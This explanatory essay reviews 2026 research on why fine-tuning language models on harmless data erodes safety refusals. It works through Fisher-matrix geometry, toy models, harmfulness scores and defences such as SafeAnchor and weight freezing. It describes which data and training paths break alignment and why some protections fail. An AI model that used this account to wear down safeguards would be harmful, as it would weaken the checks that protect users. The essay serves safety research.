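Training a model on harmful answers unsurprisingly ends its refusals. It is harder to explain why training on harmless data, such as arithmetic problems or cooking questions, also damages safety, even when it starts out in directions unrelated to safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that the path of training curves into directions that affect safety.

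### Measuring sensitivity

Springer and colleagues describe a model's sensitivity to weight changes with the Fisher information matrix, F. F is the average of ssᵀ over many safety prompts and answers drawn from the model, where s is the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the weights. A small weight change Δθ shifts the probabilities of the model's answers by about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

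A toy model with two weights, u and v, refuses half of all harmful requests. Its probability of refusing is a logistic function of its refusal score, 3u + v. F then has rows (2.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25). Moving the weights by (0.3, 0.1) raises the score by 1, and the formula gives a divergence of 0.125, close to the exact value of 0.12. Moving them equally far by (0.1, −0.3) leaves the probability of refusing unchanged.

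The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue gives the sensitivity, or sharpness, along its direction. The sensitivity subspace is spanned by the d directions with the largest eigenvalues. In the toy model, it is the line along (3, 1). Springer and colleagues assume that the aligned model already answers safety prompts ideally, so they count every change in those answers as a loss, even one that makes refusals firmer.

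Harmless fine-tuning often damages safety much more than a random weight update would. On average, a random update in n dimensions has only d/n of its squared length in a fixed d-dimensional subspace. With seven billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that is about one part in seven million. The expected safety loss from a random update of length η is η²/(2n) times the sum of F's eigenvalues. Given this gap, Springer and colleagues reject the calculation's assumptions that updates are random and that F stays the same during training.

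### A path that bends

If the first fine-tuning gradient points partly into the sensitivity subspace, damage begins at once and grows with the square of training time t, which is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. Springer and colleagues concentrate on the case where the first gradient almost misses the subspace. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. A few directions hold nearly all of the sensitivity, and each has an eigenvalue of at least λ.
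2. The first fine-tuning gradient has a component of at most ε, a small number, in those directions.
3. As the weights move, the gradient turns towards those directions at a rate of at least γ. This is the curvature coupling.

Under these conditions, they prove that the weights drift into the subspace by at least about γt²/2 − εt. Safety loss grows with the square of the drift, so they conclude that early in training it grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴. Their definition of γ already includes the sharpness of the directions, so λ should strictly be counted only once. In the example below, γ is only the rate of turning.

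Suppose there are two weights, x and y, both starting at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −ax − bxy, and the safety loss is ½λy². Training moves x at the rate a + by and y at the rate bx. At the start only x moves, which has no effect on safety. But x soon reaches about at, so y begins to move at the rate abt and reaches about abt²/2. The safety loss is then

½λ(abt²/2)² = λa²b²t⁴/8

With a = b = 1 and λ = 8, the loss is about 0.0001 at t = 0.1 and 0.0016 at t = 0.2, so doubling the time multiplies the loss by 16.

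Here, x could represent a general habit of answering directly, and y a change that weakens refusal. That change would help with the task only once the habit has developed, so the first gradient alone would not reveal the danger.

Springer and colleagues think this slow start and steep rise explain why safety often seems to collapse suddenly. But they did not measure safety loss during training, so they have not directly tested the fourth-power growth. Attack success would be a poor test, because a model that moves steadily towards a threshold can still appear to stop refusing all at once.

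### Fisher spectra and seven datasets

The experiments address the first condition and the link between sensitivity and harm. Springer and colleagues estimated F separately for each weight matrix. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails and compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection. The eigenvalues of F fell off sharply in every kind of matrix.

Some of that drop is automatic, because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a more informative comparison, between refusals and answers to harmless science questions, using 100 examples of each. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science answers. The estimated number of important directions was closer, at 8 for refusals and 11 for science answers. The uniform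 wording of refusals could again explain part of the difference.

Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. Three were ordinary: SamSum (summaries of conversations), 100 random Alpaca examples and 100 school mathematics problems. Another, Alpaca Top 100, contained harmless examples that earlier researchers had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. The others were the risky financial and bad medical advice used to study emergent misalignment, and Pure Bad, a set of 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Gemini-2.5-Flash rated the models' responses to 520 AdvBench requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

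| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
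| Pure Bad | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The overlap score is ΔWᵀFΔW, where F is the original model's Fisher matrix and ΔW is the weight update, flattened into a vector and compressed in the same way as the gradients. This is twice the safety loss that the quadratic formula predicts. In full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets had overlap scores similar to Pure Bad's, while the ordinary datasets scored much lower.

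The score was less successful with Alpaca Top 100, which it did not clearly separate from the ordinary datasets, although full fine-tuning on it made both models far more harmful. Springer and colleagues suggest that random projection added noise or that Alpaca is too varied. This case most needs explaining because the examples are harmless and the damage is large, whereas the datasets that the score did pick out contain bad advice. Mathematics is also a problem for the score, because training on school problems raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the bad-advice models, yet the ordinary datasets had low overlap.

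With LoRA, overlap had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA either introduces new dominant directions, which would make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide, or depends more on curvature coupling.

The overlap score also increases with the size of the update. Doubling every weight change quadruples the score even though the direction stays the same, so datasets that change the weights more would score higher. Dividing by the squared length of the update would test whether harmful updates point more towards the sensitive directions. Because the score is calculated from the finished update, it can't be used to tell whether training moved in those directions from the start or curved towards them later.

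That leaves the second and third conditions untested. Springer and colleagues say the second-order calculation takes too much compute, but a rough estimate of γ needs only one extra gradient. Researchers could compute the fine-tuning gradient, take a tiny step along it, compute the gradient again and measure how far it has turned towards the sensitivity subspace.

### What if the sensitive direction is frozen?

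In the two-variable example, freezing *y* prevents all the harm. Training still moves *x* to *at*, but the safety loss stays at zero because it depends only on *y*. Likewise, in any number of dimensions, if a defence removes the sensitive component from every step, the weights cannot drift into the sensitive subspace, however strongly the fine-tuning loss curves. Drift into a fixed subspace therefore cannot explain why freezing fails.

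A moving subspace can. Replace the safety loss with ½λ(y − bx²/2a)². At the starting point, this has exactly the same Fisher matrix as before, with y as the only sensitive direction. But safety now depends on keeping y close to the curve bx²/2a, so the sensitive direction turns as x grows:

| Safety loss | Loss with y free | Loss with y frozen |
|---|---|---|
| ½λy² | About λa²b²t⁴/8 | 0 |
| ½λ(y − bx²/2a)² | Almost none, growing as t⁸ | λa²b²t⁴/8 |

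In the second row, ordinary training happens to follow the safe curve, and freezing y forces the model off it. This causes as much harm as freezing y prevented in the first row.

The second row also shows a gap in the proof of the quartic law, because all three parts of the condition hold there but safety loss does not grow as t⁴. The proof subtracts an error term that can be as large as t³ and then drops it, although t³ is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The law holds if the safety loss is exactly quadratic, as in the first row. In general, it also requires that the low-loss valley not curve along with the training path. In a real model, the valley and the path would curve in exactly the same way only by coincidence, but a partial match could still reduce the damage.

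In an appendix, Springer and colleagues allow the subspace to rotate. Rotation adds a correction that weakens their lower bound, so the result holds only if curvature coupling is strong enough to outweigh it. They do not prove that rotation itself causes harm when a defence keeps the original subspace fixed, so they have not shown that the damage is "inevitable". Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), all of whom also worked on the original paper, are more cautious. In an abstract listed under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, they write that static protection "can fail".

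An incomplete frozen set is a simpler explanation than curvature for the experiments with frozen weights. If a sensitive direction were spread evenly over all the weights, freezing any two thirds of them would still let training move along the remaining component, which has 58% of the direction's length. Curvature is therefore not needed to explain why Wei and colleagues failed to protect Llama-2-7B-Chat by freezing 67% of its weights.

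The alternative pathway described earlier works even if the sensitive directions never move. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) splits the change in a layer's output into two main parts, one from the change in the layer's weights and one from the change in the activations that reach it. Freezing the layer removes only the part from its weights, so changed activations can still alter its output.

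### Do the sensitive directions move?

Guo and colleagues found some evidence that sensitivity changes during harmless training. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on about 10,000 refusals, which lowered the largest Fisher eigenvalues roughly 100-fold in most layers. They then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. The largest eigenvalue for refusals rose 11.2-fold in the output matrix of the last MLP block, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions in a model trained on science. In the middle layers, the eigenvalues for refusals kept falling.

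These figures measure how sharp the leading directions are, so they do not show whether those directions rotated. The increase in sharpness could also be a result of losing refusals rather than its cause. Guo and colleagues computed gradients for fixed refusals. If a model refuses with probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to its refusal score is 1 − p, which their method squares. When p falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the square rises from 0.0001 to 0.25, even if the weights affect the refusal score as before. But this would not explain why the middle layers became flatter.

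In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) varied the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct along two directions and compared how the loss curved before and after fine-tuning. The pattern changed much less for harmful instructions (1.46%) than for general ones (20.37%). They conclude that safety behavior survives fine-tuning but moves to less influential parts of the weight space.

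Both findings can be right. Bach and colleagues' measure compares patterns of curvature by correlation, so it would not change if the whole surface became 11 times sharper. Two directions are also too few to rule out rotation elsewhere. Bach and colleagues also measured how well the model predicts harmful text, which may stay much the same while refusals disappear. Researchers could settle the matter by finding the leading Fisher directions for refusals at several points during training and using φ to measure their overlap with the original ones. Comparing two separate samples of refusals at each point would show how much of the apparent rotation comes from sampling.

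### Damage without gradient conflict

Another common explanation for the loss of safety is gradient conflict, in which a step that helps the new task directly increases the safety loss. To test this, Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful data, then trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 examples that matched least. Attack success rose to between 53% and 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. With a second ranking method, it rose to between 62% and 71%, and for one of the three models the selected examples raised it more than random ones did.

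Avoiding the worst conflicts therefore helps but does not protect the model. This fits the argument about bending, but we should expect the same result without any bend. At a minimum of the safety loss, the safety gradient is zero, so no step conflicts with it. A step can still lie in the sensitivity subspace and raise the safety loss sharply. In the two-variable example, moving y from 0 to 0.1 raises the safety loss by 0.005λ, although the safety gradient at y = 0 is zero.

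*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* reports this effect in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers fine-tuned it on a narrow task and then resumed training on general text. They split the degradation of the fine-tuned behavior into a part due to gradient conflict and a part due to curvature. The curvature part became more important when the earlier fine-tuning had used a higher proportion of narrow data. This supports the idea that curvature can erase a behavior without gradient conflict. However, the curvature here is that of the old behavior's loss function, while Springer and colleagues' theorem relies on the curvature of the new task's loss function, so their mechanism still needs its own test.

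The basic Fisher formula has stronger support. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues used it to predict how much alignment Llama-3-8B would lose across 30 tasks, and the predictions explained 99.1% of the variation. They also derived a quadratic law for successive tasks rather than a quartic one. The two laws describe different situations. If every task pushes the weights equally far in a sensitive direction, the displacement grows in proportion to the number of tasks, and the alignment loss grows as the square of that number. A quartic law requires the displacement to grow as the square of time.

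The optimiser can also move the weights into the subspace. The theorem assumes gradient flow, in which the weights always move exactly along the gradient, but most language-model training uses Adam, which rescales each weight's step. Adam's first step moves nearly every weight by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. For example, a gradient of (1, 0.001) is almost perpendicular to the second weight's axis, but the resulting step moves both weights about equally, which a defence that checks only the gradient would miss.

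Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues offer a rival geometric account. They prove that, for a squared-error loss, fine-tuning must cause a minimum change on unrelated inputs. The size of that minimum depends on how much the directions that affect the training examples overlap with those that affect the other inputs. In this account, the shared directions cause the damage even if the path doesn't bend.

### Defences that update the protected directions

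Many defences compute a safety subspace once and keep it fixed. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) does this for guard models, which screen the inputs and outputs of other systems. Springer and colleagues argue that a defence should instead track the subspace as the model changes.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on medicine, law and programming in turn. Before the first task, they used 500 safety examples to find the main Fisher directions among the LoRA parameters. During training, they removed most or all of each gradient's component along those directions. After each task, they recomputed the directions and merged them with the old ones.

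A combined score for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with ordinary LoRA, but only to 85.2 with SafeAnchor. SafeAnchor averaged 61.4 on the three subjects, compared with 62.7 for ordinary LoRA. Results for Mistral-7B-Instruct were similar. SafeAnchor also penalises changes in the model's answers to safety prompts and retrains on safety examples if refusals decline too far. The retraining was needed only three times in 15 task runs, but the penalty applied throughout, so the overall scores don't show how much the updated subspace contributed. The subspace also stayed fixed during each task, when curvature would bend training towards safety-sensitive directions.

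Other methods use curvature or weight movement without following a subspace. To estimate the risk of each example, Wang and colleagues track how far the weights have drifted towards dangerous directions during training. Bach and colleagues repair a model after training by raising its loss on harmful text, mainly along directions that have little effect on its ordinary task.

Guo and colleagues tested ASAM, a training method that favors flat regions of the loss. After 100 Alpaca examples, attack success on the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 63.3% with ASAM and 75.4% with ordinary full fine-tuning. The difference was larger on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (32.7% with ASAM and 63.6% with full fine-tuning), but it vanished after 5,000 examples. LoRA kept attack success lower on both models, though on Llama it still rose from 2.4% after 100 examples to 44.8% after 5,000.

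The full fine-tuning in these comparisons was unusually destructive. Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With LoRA, the score was still 65.3% after 5,000 examples. Some of LoRA's advantage may therefore come from changing the model less overall, not from avoiding its safety-sensitive directions.
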